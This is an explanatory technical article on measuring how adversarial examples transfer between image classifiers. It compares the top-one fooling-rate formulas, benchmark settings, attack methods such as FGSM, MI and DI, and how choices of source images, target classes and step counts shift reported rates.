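# Measuring how adversarial examples transfer between models: top-one fooling rates and class ranks

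## Adversarial examples, transfer and a classifier's ordering of classes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs that look to a person like the same object before and after the change, while an image classifier gives the altered copy an obviously wrong label. Adversarial examples made for one model often work on another, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a company's model can build the altered image using a different model, then submit it to the company's.

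To measure transfer, researchers make adversarial examples on one network, run them through another and count the successes. Success can be defined in more than one way, because a classifier scores every class as well as choosing a label.

### From scores to an ordering

Most of the classifiers in this literature sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each photograph the network's last layer produces 1,000 raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

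$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so sorting by either one produces the same order. The label is simply the class in first place.

The table shows how an invented classifier with five classes scores a photograph of a tabby cat and two altered copies. It gives each class's logit, with its probability and rank in brackets.

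| Class | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabby cat | 5.0 (69.5%, 1st) | 3.0 (30.4%, 2nd) | 0.5 (2.9%, 5th) |
| lynx | 4.0 (25.6%, 2nd) | 3.5 (50.1%, 1st) | 3.5 (58.0%, 1st) |
| fox | 2.0 (3.5%, 3rd) | 2.0 (11.2%, 3rd) | 2.5 (21.4%, 2nd) |
| dog | 1.0 (1.3%, 4th) | 1.5 (6.8%, 4th) | 2.0 (13.0%, 3rd) |
| toaster | −1.0 (0.2%, 5th) | 0.0 (1.5%, 5th) | 1.0 (4.8%, 4th) |

The classifier labels both copies "lynx", so the top-one fooling rate counts them the same. But "cat" is still a close second for copy A and has dropped to last for copy B.

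The original photograph is the clean image, and its true class is tabby cat. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any label other than the true class, so both copies are successes. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a specific wrong label, called the target class, which the attacker chose beforehand. If the target class was "toaster", both copies failed, even though "toaster" moved up one place in the ranking for copy B.

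An attacker who could change an image without limit could easily fool a classifier, so studies set a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow. The budget usually caps the change to each colour value of each pixel. Under a budget of 16/255, no value may change by more than 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments at 16 or below because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

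The attacker builds the adversarial example on the source model, with full access to its weights, and then gives the finished image to a different network, the victim model. An attack on the source is "white-box" and an attack on the victim is "black-box". These names vary between papers. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call the source the surrogate model and the victim the target model, a term that is easy to confuse with the target class.

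### How researchers found transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and made the first transfer measurements. They used six simple classifiers and the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each classifier, they searched for the smallest changes that would make it misread every digit, then tested the other five on the altered digits. Error rates on those five ranged from 2% to 87.1%. One classifier misread 21.2% of the unaltered digits, so its 21.1% error rate on examples made for one of the neural networks is not evidence of transfer.

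Their more surprising result came from training two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Adversarial examples made for the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size produced only 2.7%. The smallest perturbation that fools the source model moves an image only just past that model's decision boundary, which is probably why enlarging the perturbations slightly helped so much.

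Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks trained on separate data share a weakness because they behave almost linearly and learn similar weights for the same task. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. Tiny changes to each pixel can therefore add up to a large shift in the output when there are many pixels. If the networks' weights are similar, a change that fools one tends to fool the others.

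If adversarial examples transfer because models are close to linear, models should also tend to agree on the wrong answer, and to a fair degree they did. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to a plain softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when a much less linear type of classifier replaced the softmax one, and the researchers conceded that linearity does not explain every shared mistake. In an early look at how an attack changes all of a classifier's scores, they also plotted the ten logits for a single handwritten 4 as the perturbation grew. The lines were made up of nearly straight pieces.

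*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested transfer between neural networks and other kinds of model. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial digits built on a logistic regression model, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The deep neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. Papernot and colleagues also attacked classification services run by Amazon and Google. They used 800 queries to each service to train a stand-in model, then built adversarial examples on it. Amazon's service misclassified 96.19% of these examples and Google's 88.94%.

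### What the common attacks optimise

Nearly all the attacks in later sections are designed to raise the source model's loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the true class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. For the cat photograph it is 0.36 on the clean image, 1.19 on copy A and 3.54 on copy B. For each pixel value, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. A targeted attack instead uses the gradient to lower the loss for the target class.

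**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $y$ the true class, $J$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the budget.

**I-FGSM**, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method", takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and clipping the image to keep it within the budget. **PGD** (projected gradient descent) is essentially the same procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points within the budget and found that the final losses were very close together. They took this as a sign that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much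 better on the source model.

An attack that does better on the source model does not always transfer better to the victim, though. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, describe the problem as overfitting, in which many greedy steps fit the image to quirks of one network that other networks lack. The next attacks are different ways of preventing this overfitting.

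**MI**, the momentum method from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along it, which steadies the direction between steps. **DI**, the input-diversity method of Xie and colleagues, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing a gradient, half the time in their experiments, so that the perturbation has to work on varied versions of the image. The two methods are easy to combine. Xie and colleagues compared them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 15/255. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that the source model, Inception-v3, and the victim, Inception-v4, each misclassified.

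| Attack | Source | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% |
| DI | 99.9% | 35.5% |
| MI | 99.9% | 36.6% |
| MI and DI together | 99.9% | 63.9% |

These networks are old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The pattern still matters because four of the five attacks are indistinguishable on the source model but differ by a factor of four on the victim model.

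Even the combined attack fooled an Inception-v3 model trained partly on adversarial examples only 14.3% of the time. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, noticed that defended models base their predictions on different regions of the image than ordinary models do. Their method, **TI**, raises the loss over many copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels, so that the perturbation depends less on exact position. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so they compute one gradient and blur it. This gives nearly the same result because a network responds almost identically to a slightly shifted image. Their best attack fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average.

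None of these additions improves transfer in every setting. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input diversity can reduce transfer when the source model is robust, and that the resizing causes most of the reduction.

The last approach is to attack several source models at once, on the theory that a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to fool another model. The attacker can average the models' probabilities, losses or logits. In their 2017 momentum experiments, Dong and colleagues found that averaging logits worked best.

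### Wrong labels transfer, chosen labels mostly do not

Early transfer studies used small images and few classes, and none had tested whether a target class carries over from one model to another. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested untargeted and targeted attacks on five ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, and for each one they chose by hand a target class far in meaning from the true class. Each network served in turn as source and as victim. The attack optimised the loss for 100 steps with the Adam optimiser.

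Untargeted examples transferred readily. Depending on the pair of models, the victim classified between 5% and 39% of them correctly. Random noise of about the same size left every network at least 66% accurate.

The source model classified every targeted example as its target class, but the victim models did so for between 0% and 4% of the images.

Liu and colleagues used large perturbations, with a root-mean-square change over all pixel values of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale. Under a 16/255 budget, that measure cannot exceed 16. When the change was only about 1.2 to 1.6, the untargeted examples hardly transferred either, and victim models classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. The finding that untargeted examples transfer readily therefore holds for a large budget and has to be checked again for a small one.

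To explain the transfer rates, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that each network gave as they moved one photograph, of an anemone fish, along two directions: the gradient of VGG-16 and a random one. The regions where the networks gave the true class had closely matching boundaries, so an image that one network misclassified was usually misclassified by the others too. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, but a targeted attack must produce a particular one, and no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels on this map. The map fits the measured rates, though a single photograph is thin evidence. Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other. This counts against the simple linear account of transfer, in which similar weights should make the gradients point in roughly the same direction.

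Targeted attacks transferred much better when they were built against four networks at once and tested on the fifth. The held-out network gave the target class for 11% to 46% of the images. These perturbations were larger, at about 30, but size alone does not explain the improvement, since single-source attacks of that size reached only 0% to 5%. With the same approach, at least 94% of untargeted examples fooled the held-out network.

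Liu and colleagues based these rates on the victim's top-ranked class, and their appendix gives a second set based on whether a class is among the victim's first five. With GoogLeNet as source and ResNet-101 as victim, 62 of the 100 untargeted examples fooled the victim. Yet the true class was still in the first five for 71 of the 100, so in 33 of the 62 successes it had only dropped to between second and fifth place. When ResNet-152 was the held-out victim of the four-network targeted attack, the target class came first for 38% of the images and was in the first five for 87%, so for 49% of the images the attack counted as a failure even though the target class ranked second to fifth.

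Gu and colleagues call the fooling rate, which depends only on the top-ranked class, the most popular measure of transfer. *Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) instead proposes recording the exact position of the true or target class, a measure called interest class rank. This still gives the position of only one class and leaves out the other 999. The victim model ranks every class for each image, and each metric keeps some part of that ranking, so choosing a metric means deciding which part a given comparison of attacks or models needs.

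## Setting up a transfer test: models, images, target classes and attack settings

Before computing a fooling rate, researchers have to choose the source and victim networks, the photographs, the perturbation budget, the number of steps and, for a targeted attack, the target classes. Changing just one of these choices can change which of two attacks looks better, so a fooling rate is hard to interpret without knowing them.

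In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under shared settings, because earlier papers had often compared attacks on unequal terms. Their settings are a useful worked example.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Source model | ResNet-50 for most attacks |
| Convolutional networks | ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 |
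| Transformers | ViT, PiT, Visformer, Swin |
| Defended victims | AT, HGD, RS, NRP, DiffPure |
| Images | 1,000 ImageNet-compatible photographs, resized to 224 × 224 pixels |
| Target classes | One per photograph, supplied with the image set |
| Perturbation budget | 16/255 |
| Step size | 1.6/255 |
| Number of steps | 10 untargeted, 300 targeted |

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, while vision transformers cut it into patches and compare the patches with each other. Of the five defences, AT is a network trained on adversarial examples, RS (randomised smoothing) takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, and the other three try to remove the perturbation before classifying. The benchmark is new, but its undefended networks date from 2014 to 2021.

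### Source and victim models

ResNet-50 is both the source and one of the eight undefended networks, so only the other seven measure transfer. Wang and colleagues still include ResNet-50 in their averages, which narrows some gaps between attacks. Over all 13 networks and defences, the average fooling rate is 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM. But I-FGSM fools ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for FGSM. Without ResNet-50, the averages are 28.7% for FGSM and 21.7% for I-FGSM, so the gap grows from 2.6 to 7 points.

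The mix of victim models also affects the measured fooling rate. On the same images, the momentum attack, MI, fools the three convolutional victims 50% of the time on average and the four transformers only 23%. Testing only convolutional victims would therefore give a rate about twice as high as testing only transformers.

The choice of source model can change which victim looks most vulnerable. *Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* reports I-FGSM attacks built on two source models with the same budget and number of steps. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that fooled each victim.

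| Victim | From ResNet-50 | From DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 85.2% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16 | 76.4% | 84.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 77.3% | 79.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.8% | 45.7% |

ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50. Of the four target models, it is the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made on ResNet-50, but only the third easiest with those made on DenseNet-121. Inception-v3 is the hardest to fool with either set. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, also found Inception-v3 hard to fool with examples made on ResNet-50. They suggested that its more complex design, which includes filters of several sizes, might be the reason.

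Identifying a network requires naming its trained weights as well as its architecture, because two teams that both write "ResNet-50" may have tested different networks. Wang and colleagues warn about this problem with torchvision, a popular library of pretrained networks. Its newer ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the old ones. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer weights, which a researcher gets by setting the weights option to "DEFAULT".

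They do not give figures for the effect of the update, but an earlier experiment shows how much weights can matter. Zhao and colleagues attacked three ResNet-50 source models that differed only in their training. One was trained normally, one was adversarially trained, and one learned from soft labels, which spread probability over several classes instead of marking one as correct.

| Training of the ResNet-50 source | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
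|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.6% | 79.6% | 72.7% |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 77.7% | 68.7% |
| Soft labels | 62.8% | 95.9% | 93.5% |

Adversarially training the source model raised the success rate on Inception-v3 by 22 points but slightly lowered it on the other two victim models. This training was meant to produce a better source, so a routine library update may well have a smaller effect. Still, a 20-point difference is as large as many of the improvements that papers on new attacks report.

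### Source images

The benchmark's 1,000 photographs come from a set made for a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Many researchers use this set, which makes their results easier to compare. Others draw their own sample from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and usually keep only those that every network in the study classifies correctly. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 such photographs, up to five from each class.

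In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) ran a large-scale test of the usual assumption that any correctly classified photograph is as good as any other. They found 19,025 validation photographs that seven networks, including two vision transformers, all classified correctly. They then used each network in turn to attack every photograph with three methods, including MI, and checked whether the other six networks' predictions changed.

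Transfer success rates between models differed by up to 12.5% across random samples of 1,000 photographs drawn from the 19,025. Most pairs of samples would differ by less, but two teams could still run the same attack on the same networks, each with 1,000 images, and report noticeably different rates.

Ozbulak and colleagues added ordinary noise to photographs or changed their contrast, within the same limit as their attacks. They called a photograph fragile if this changed the label that at least one network gave it, and 9,615 photographs, about half, were fragile. Adversarial examples made from the fragile photographs transferred far more often than those made from the other half, even though the attacks and networks were the same.

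Their test made attacks easier than most tests do. The noise budget was 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255, and larger noise changes more labels. They also checked the victims after every step and counted a success if the label changed at any point. An attacker without access to the victim cannot do this and must commit to one final image. Two of the seven networks, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, are small and fairly inaccurate, which probably explains many of the fragile photographs. The effect may differ in size on the 2026 benchmark, but there is no reason to think that its photographs are all equally easy to attack.

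Ozbulak and colleagues kept only photographs that every network classified correctly, which removed 62% of the validation set and left the easier photographs. With this filter, adding one weak network to a study also removes photographs from the set used to test every other pair of networks.

Repeating an experiment on the same photographs does not show how much the results would change with different ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples*, ran 23 attacks five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen of the attacks involve no randomness and gave identical results each time. For the other seven, the standard deviation was at most 1.3 percentage points, which measures only the randomness inside the attack, such as DI's random resizing. Running all the attacks on the same photographs makes the comparison between them fairer, but the rates may still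 differ from another team's.

### Target classes

Liu and colleagues chose their target classes by hand, which is impractical for thousands of images. Most researchers pick a class at random. Another option is the least likely class, which a network ranks last on the clean image and which is usually the hardest target. Some untargeted attacks also steer towards the least likely class, but any wrong label counts as a success.

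In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) chose target classes that ranked 2nd, 10th, 100th, 500th or 1,000th on the clean image. They made adversarial examples from 5,000 photographs on DenseNet-121 and tested them on ResNet-50. They compared MI with their own method, pair-wise alignment, which makes the network's internal features for the image resemble those for a photograph of the target class. The table gives the targeted success rates.

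| Target's rank before the attack | MI | Pair-wise alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 52.8% | 38.0% |
| 10th | 23.6% | 21.1% |
| 100th | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| 500th | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 1,000th | 0.2% | 1.7% |

MI's success rate falls by a factor of more than 200 from the top of the table to the bottom. If a network already gives "lynx" a fairly high score on a cat photograph, a small perturbation can change its prediction to "lynx", but changing it to "toaster" takes a much larger one. MI succeeds more often than pair-wise alignment when the target class ranks 2nd or 10th, but less often from 100th place on.

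With random targets, Gao and colleagues measured success rates of 2.4% for MI and 6.1% for pair-wise alignment. From these rates alone, a reader couldn't tell that MI is the better attack on near targets. The rates also depend heavily on whether a few easy targets happen to be drawn. Interpolating between MI's five rates in the table gives an average of about 2.1% over all possible targets, close to the 2.4% measured. By this estimate, about half of MI's successes come from targets ranked in the first 100, which a random draw picks only a tenth of the time. In a test with 1,000 photographs, 2.4% is 24 successes, so a few more or fewer easy targets would visibly change the result. This is why Gao and colleagues say that random targets make transfer results fluctuate.

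The benchmark partly avoids this problem by supplying a fixed target with each image, so no attack gets easier targets than another. The average still mixes near and far targets. Choosing targets by rank separates them, as long as the researchers say which network's ranking they used, since two networks will not put 1,000 classes in the same order.

Gao and colleagues ran each attack for only 20 steps, with a perturbation budget of about 18/255. Wang and colleagues use 300 steps for targeted attacks, and the crossover between MI and pair-wise alignment might occur at a different point with that many steps.

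### Step size and number of steps

The number of steps has caused more confusion than any other setting. In the 2026 benchmark, 54.6% of single-step FGSM's adversarial examples fool VGG-16, compared with 36.5% for ten-step I-FGSM. FGSM also has a higher fooling rate than I-FGSM on the other six undefended victims. Wang and colleagues give the usual explanation, that I-FGSM overfits to the source model. If so, adding more steps should lower the fooling rate on victim models further.

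*Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) reports the opposite result, from an experiment that varied the number of steps and the step size separately. Researchers usually set the number of steps to the budget divided by the step size, so a smaller step always comes with more steps, which makes it impossible to tell which of the two affects transfer. The experiment used ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255. More steps improved transfer at a fixed step size, and larger steps improved it at a fixed number of steps, especially when there were few steps. Given enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM.

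Both studies used a 1,000-image ImageNet-compatible set, the same budget and the same source architecture, so their results can be compared. The first two columns are from the 2026 benchmark and the last is from the 2022 experiments.

| Victim | FGSM | I-FGSM, 10 steps of 1.6/255 | I-FGSM, 20 steps of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 76.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 77.3% |
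| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 34.8% |

The comparison is rough, because the two groups may have used different pretrained weights, and the 2022 version of VGG-16 has extra normalisation layers. But the last column is at least about double the middle one for every victim, and the 2022 curves show the same reversal within a single set-up. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that one big step transfers better than many small ones only when the small steps are ten steps of 1.6/255, and the claim is wrong in general.

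Part of the explanation is the size of the perturbation, because not every attack uses the whole budget. FGSM does (except where a value would fall outside the 0 to 255 scale), so for an image with $n$ pixel values and a budget of $\epsilon$, the overall size of its perturbation, the $L_2$ norm, is

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change to value $j$. No perturbation within the budget can be larger.

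With I-FGSM, a pixel value can change direction from one step to the next. A value that goes up in seven of the ten steps and down in three ends up $4 \times 1.6 = 6.4$ from where it started, well short of the limit of 16. Only a value that moves the same way in all ten steps reaches the limit. With 20 steps of 4/255, four net steps in one direction are enough, which lets many more values reach it. In the 2022 experiment, the $L_2$ norm and the transfer rate both rose as I-FGSM took more steps.

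Perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation, as the 2022 researchers point out. FGSM's perturbation is already as large as the budget allows, so if only size mattered, I-FGSM could at best match FGSM. It does better, so its extra steps must also find a better direction. The correlation between size and transfer is also weaker evidence than it looks, because extra steps also raise the source model's loss, and any of these changes could be improving transfer.

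More steps do not help every attack. Zhao and colleagues tested MI and two related momentum attacks with up to 100 steps. The untargeted success rates of all three stopped rising within 10 steps, then stayed flat or fell. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, I-FGSM with momentum kept improving and then reached a plateau. The difference may be due to the source model, which was Inception-v3 in the first case and ResNet-50 in the second. In their large comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran momentum attacks for 10 steps and most other iterative attacks for 50, so that each had enough steps to reach its full strength.

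Giving every attack the same number of steps, as in the benchmark, favours attacks that improve quickly, even though it looks fairer. Plotting the success rate against the number of steps avoids having to choose between the two approaches and shows whether an attack was still improving when it stopped.

Targeted attacks usually need more steps because they have to reach one particular class. The benchmark uses 300 steps of 1.6/255, which add up to 30 times the budget of 16/255. The attack therefore has to clip the image repeatedly to stay within the budget, and most steps rearrange a perturbation that is already close to full size.

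### Comparing attacks of different kinds

Wang and colleagues sort attacks into six categories by what they change: the gradient calculation, the input image, the loss, the source model, the number of source models, or the whole procedure, by training a generator to produce the perturbation. They advise comparing attacks within a category, because attacks from different categories can work together. The benchmark's version of DI, for example, includes MI's momentum by default. The difference between its 71.0% on VGG-16 and MI's 57.9% therefore measures what DI adds to MI, and DI's performance alone remains unknown from this comparison.

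Zhao and colleagues found that about half of the papers they examined added a new attack to an old one and compared the combination with the old attack alone. The original test of TI, for instance, compared the combination of TI and DI with one of the two alone, so it didn't show whether TI was better than DI. Zhao and colleagues recommend testing only the core technique of each attack, with the same settings for all attacks in a category.

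Attacks often differ in how many altered copies of the image they use at each step. Later input attacks average the gradient over several copies, while DI and TI originally used only one. When Zhao and colleagues gave all five input attacks the same number of copies, DI, the oldest, performed best. Their 2022 results, with five copies each, report that DI fooled VGG-19 99.1% of the time, while Admix, a newer attack that blends in parts of other photographs, fooled it 83.5% of the time.

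In the benchmark, these two attacks rank in the opposite order, with Admix at 79.9% on VGG-16 and DI at 71.0%. The number of steps and the use of momentum also differ, so the number of copies may not be the only cause. But DEM, a variant of DI that averages over several resized copies, reaches 93.1% in the same benchmark, which makes the number of copies the most likely explanation.

Extra copies also take more computing time. Ten steps with five copies take 50 gradient calculations, as many as 50 steps with one copy. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report this computing time, because a new attack may otherwise look better only because it used more computation. Even with shared settings, several newer attacks in the benchmark do worse than older ones. AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign function with a smoother one and adapts its step size, averages 36.3%, compared with 38.3% for MI.

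### Saving the adversarial example

During an attack, pixel values are usually floating-point numbers, so a value of 100 can become 101.6 after one step of 1.6. Ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 101.6 has to become 102 or 101. Wang and colleagues warn that several research teams skip this conversion and test the victim model directly on the floating-point image. They recommend saving each adversarial example as a PNG or JPG and loading it again before the test, because an attacker would normally have to send a file.

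They do not measure how much saving the images to files changes the results. For PNG the effect is probably small, because the format stores whole-number pixel values exactly, and rounding to whole numbers moves each value by at most 0.5, compared with a budget of 16. JPG compression alters the images more, because it discards fine detail, which can include part of the perturbation, and can push some pixel values beyond the budget. Researchers should say which format they used and, if it was JPG, save the clean images the same way to check that compression alone does not change their predicted labels.

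## Counting top-one successes: which examples go into the fooling rate

In the 2026 benchmark, ten-step I-FGSM has a fooling rate of 36.5% on VGG-16, the highest among the seven undefended victims, and 39.7% on AT, the adversarially trained victim. AT's rate is probably higher because the model misclassifies many photographs before anyone alters them, and Wang and colleagues count those mistakes as successes for the attack. The higher rate is therefore not good evidence that the defence made the model easier to fool.

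Some other researchers leave out images that the victim model already misclassified before the attack, and some leave out adversarial examples that failed on the source model. They call the result a fooling rate, an attack success rate, a transfer rate or an error rate, and readers can rarely tell from the name which examples they counted.

### The formulas

All versions of the fooling rate need only top-one labels. Below, $s(x)$ and $v(x)$ are the labels that the source and the victim give the clean image $x$, $x_{adv}$ is the adversarial example, $y$ is the true class and $N$ is the number of images. $\#\{\ldots\}$ is the number of images that meet the conditions in the braces.

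Wang and colleagues divide the victim's errors on adversarial examples by the number of examples:

$$R_{all} = \frac{\#\{v(x_{adv}) \neq y\}}{N}$$

An image that the victim misclassified before the attack counts as a success if the victim still misclassifies it afterwards. This has little effect on the fooling rate when the victims classify nearly all the clean images correctly, but it inflates the rate for a less accurate victim. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) uses the same formula, after a check that the attacking models classify almost all the clean images correctly.

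Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, count label changes instead of errors. They tested attacks on the attacked network itself, but the formula works equally well for a victim:

$$R_{change} = \frac{\#\{v(x_{adv}) \neq v(x)\}}{N}$$

A fooling rate that counts every changed prediction does not depend on the true class, so a researcher can compute it on unlabelled photographs. But it also counts images whose prediction changed from one wrong class to another, or from wrong to right. Mopuri and colleagues avoided both cases by using 10,000 photographs that were correctly classified to begin with, so every changed prediction in their test was an error.

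The survey by Gu and colleagues counts only adversarial examples that fooled the source:

$$R_{source} = \frac{\#\{s(x_{adv}) \neq y,\; v(x_{adv}) \neq y\}}{\#\{s(x_{adv}) \neq y\}}$$

Counting only the examples that fool the source model is closest to the everyday meaning of "transfer", since an example that failed on the source has no success to carry over. However, the survey's own glossary defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the victim model misclassifies, which is the formula Wang and colleagues use.

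A fourth version keeps only images that the victim first got right. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, used it to compare 60 networks that sort pictures of faces into authentic and manipulated:

$$R_{victim} = \frac{\#\{v(x) = y,\; v(x_{adv}) \neq y\}}{\#\{v(x) = y\}}$$

They left out the fakes that a detector already missed because detectors differ in how many fakes they miss without any attack. This separates the attack's effect from the detector's ordinary mistakes.

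The strictest version comes from a doctoral thesis on machine unlearning, the problem of making a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, requires that both models first got the image right and that the attack then fooled the source:

$$R_{both} = \frac{\#\{s(x) = v(x) = y,\; s(x_{adv}) \neq y,\; v(x_{adv}) \neq y\}}{\#\{s(x) = v(x) = y,\; s(x_{adv}) \neq y\}}$$

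### One test, five rates

Suppose a researcher attacks 1,000 images, 800 of which the victim model classifies correctly before the attack. After the attack, it misclassifies 440 images, of which 250 are newly wrong and 190 were wrong already. The perturbation happened to correct the other 10 of its 200 original mistakes.

The source misclassifies 950 of the adversarial examples, and the victim misclassifies 430 of those. For 740 images, both models classified the original correctly and the attack then fooled the source. The victim misclassifies the adversarial versions of 245 of those images.

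These counts do not determine how many labels changed, because some of the 190 images that stayed misclassified may have moved from one wrong class to another. If 60 of them did, the label changed on 250 + 10 + 60 = 320 images.

| Examples in the denominator | What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Victim wrong | 440 of 1,000 | 44.0% |
| All | Victim's label changed | 320 of 1,000 | 32.0% |
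| Those that fooled the source | Victim wrong | 430 of 950 | 45.3% |
| Those whose clean image the victim got right | Victim wrong | 250 of 800 | 31.3% |
| Those whose clean image both got right and that fooled the source | Victim wrong | 245 of 740 | 33.1% |

The same attack on the same two networks therefore has a fooling rate anywhere between 31.3% and 45.3%.

Most of the spread comes from the victim's clean errors. If $a$ is the victim's accuracy on the clean images and $w$ is the share of its original mistakes that it still makes after the attack, then

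$$R_{all} = a\,R_{victim} + (1 - a)\,w$$

In the example, this is 0.8 × 31.25% + 0.2 × 95% = 25% + 19% = 44%, of which 19 percentage points are unrelated to the attack.

A useful check on any of these formulas is to try it on an "attack" that returns the clean image unchanged. The victim's error rate over all examples is then 20%, even though the attack did nothing. The label-change rate and the rate over images the victim originally got right are both zero, as they should be. The strictest rate is undefined, because the attack fools the source on none of the images that both models got right.

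The rate over examples that fooled the source does worst on this check. Suppose the source misclassifies 90 of the clean images and the victim misclassifies 70 of those 90, which is plausible because some photographs are hard for every network. The formula then gives 70 out of 90, or 77.8%, for an attack that changed nothing. Real attacks fool the source on far more images, which makes the effect smaller, but the rate still counts images that were misclassified before the attack.

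A reader cannot always convert one rate into the other. In the benchmark, I-FGSM fools its source, ResNet-50, on 996 of the 1,000 images and VGG-16 on 365. At least 361 images must therefore fool both models, which puts the survey's rate between 36.2% and 36.6%, close to the published 36.5%. FGSM fools ResNet-50 on only 492 images and VGG-16 on 546. Anywhere from 38 to 492 images could fool both, so the survey's rate could be between 7.7% and 100%. Leaving out the failures on the source therefore hardly changes the rate for iterative attacks that nearly always fool the source, but it can change the rate a great deal for single-step attacks.

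### How much of AT's 40% did the attacks cause?

The benchmark's results on its five defended victims show how clean errors can affect a published table. All the attacks below use ResNet-50 as the source, and the last column gives results on the undefended VGG-16 for comparison. OPS computes gradients under many random transformations of the image, and DRA fine-tunes the source model before attacking it.

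| Attack | AT | RS | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% | 36.5% |
| FGSM | 40.0% | 26.8% | 8.8% | 53.1% | 15.8% | 54.6% |
| MI | 40.6% | 27.4% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% | 57.9% |
| DI | 41.4% | 28.8% | 42.0% | 58.3% | 19.9% | 71.0% |
| TI | 41.7% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 56.6% | 32.3% | 57.9% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 69.4% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 98.8% |
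| DRA | 70.8% | 85.7% | 93.2% | 86.4% | 75.3% | 96.8% |

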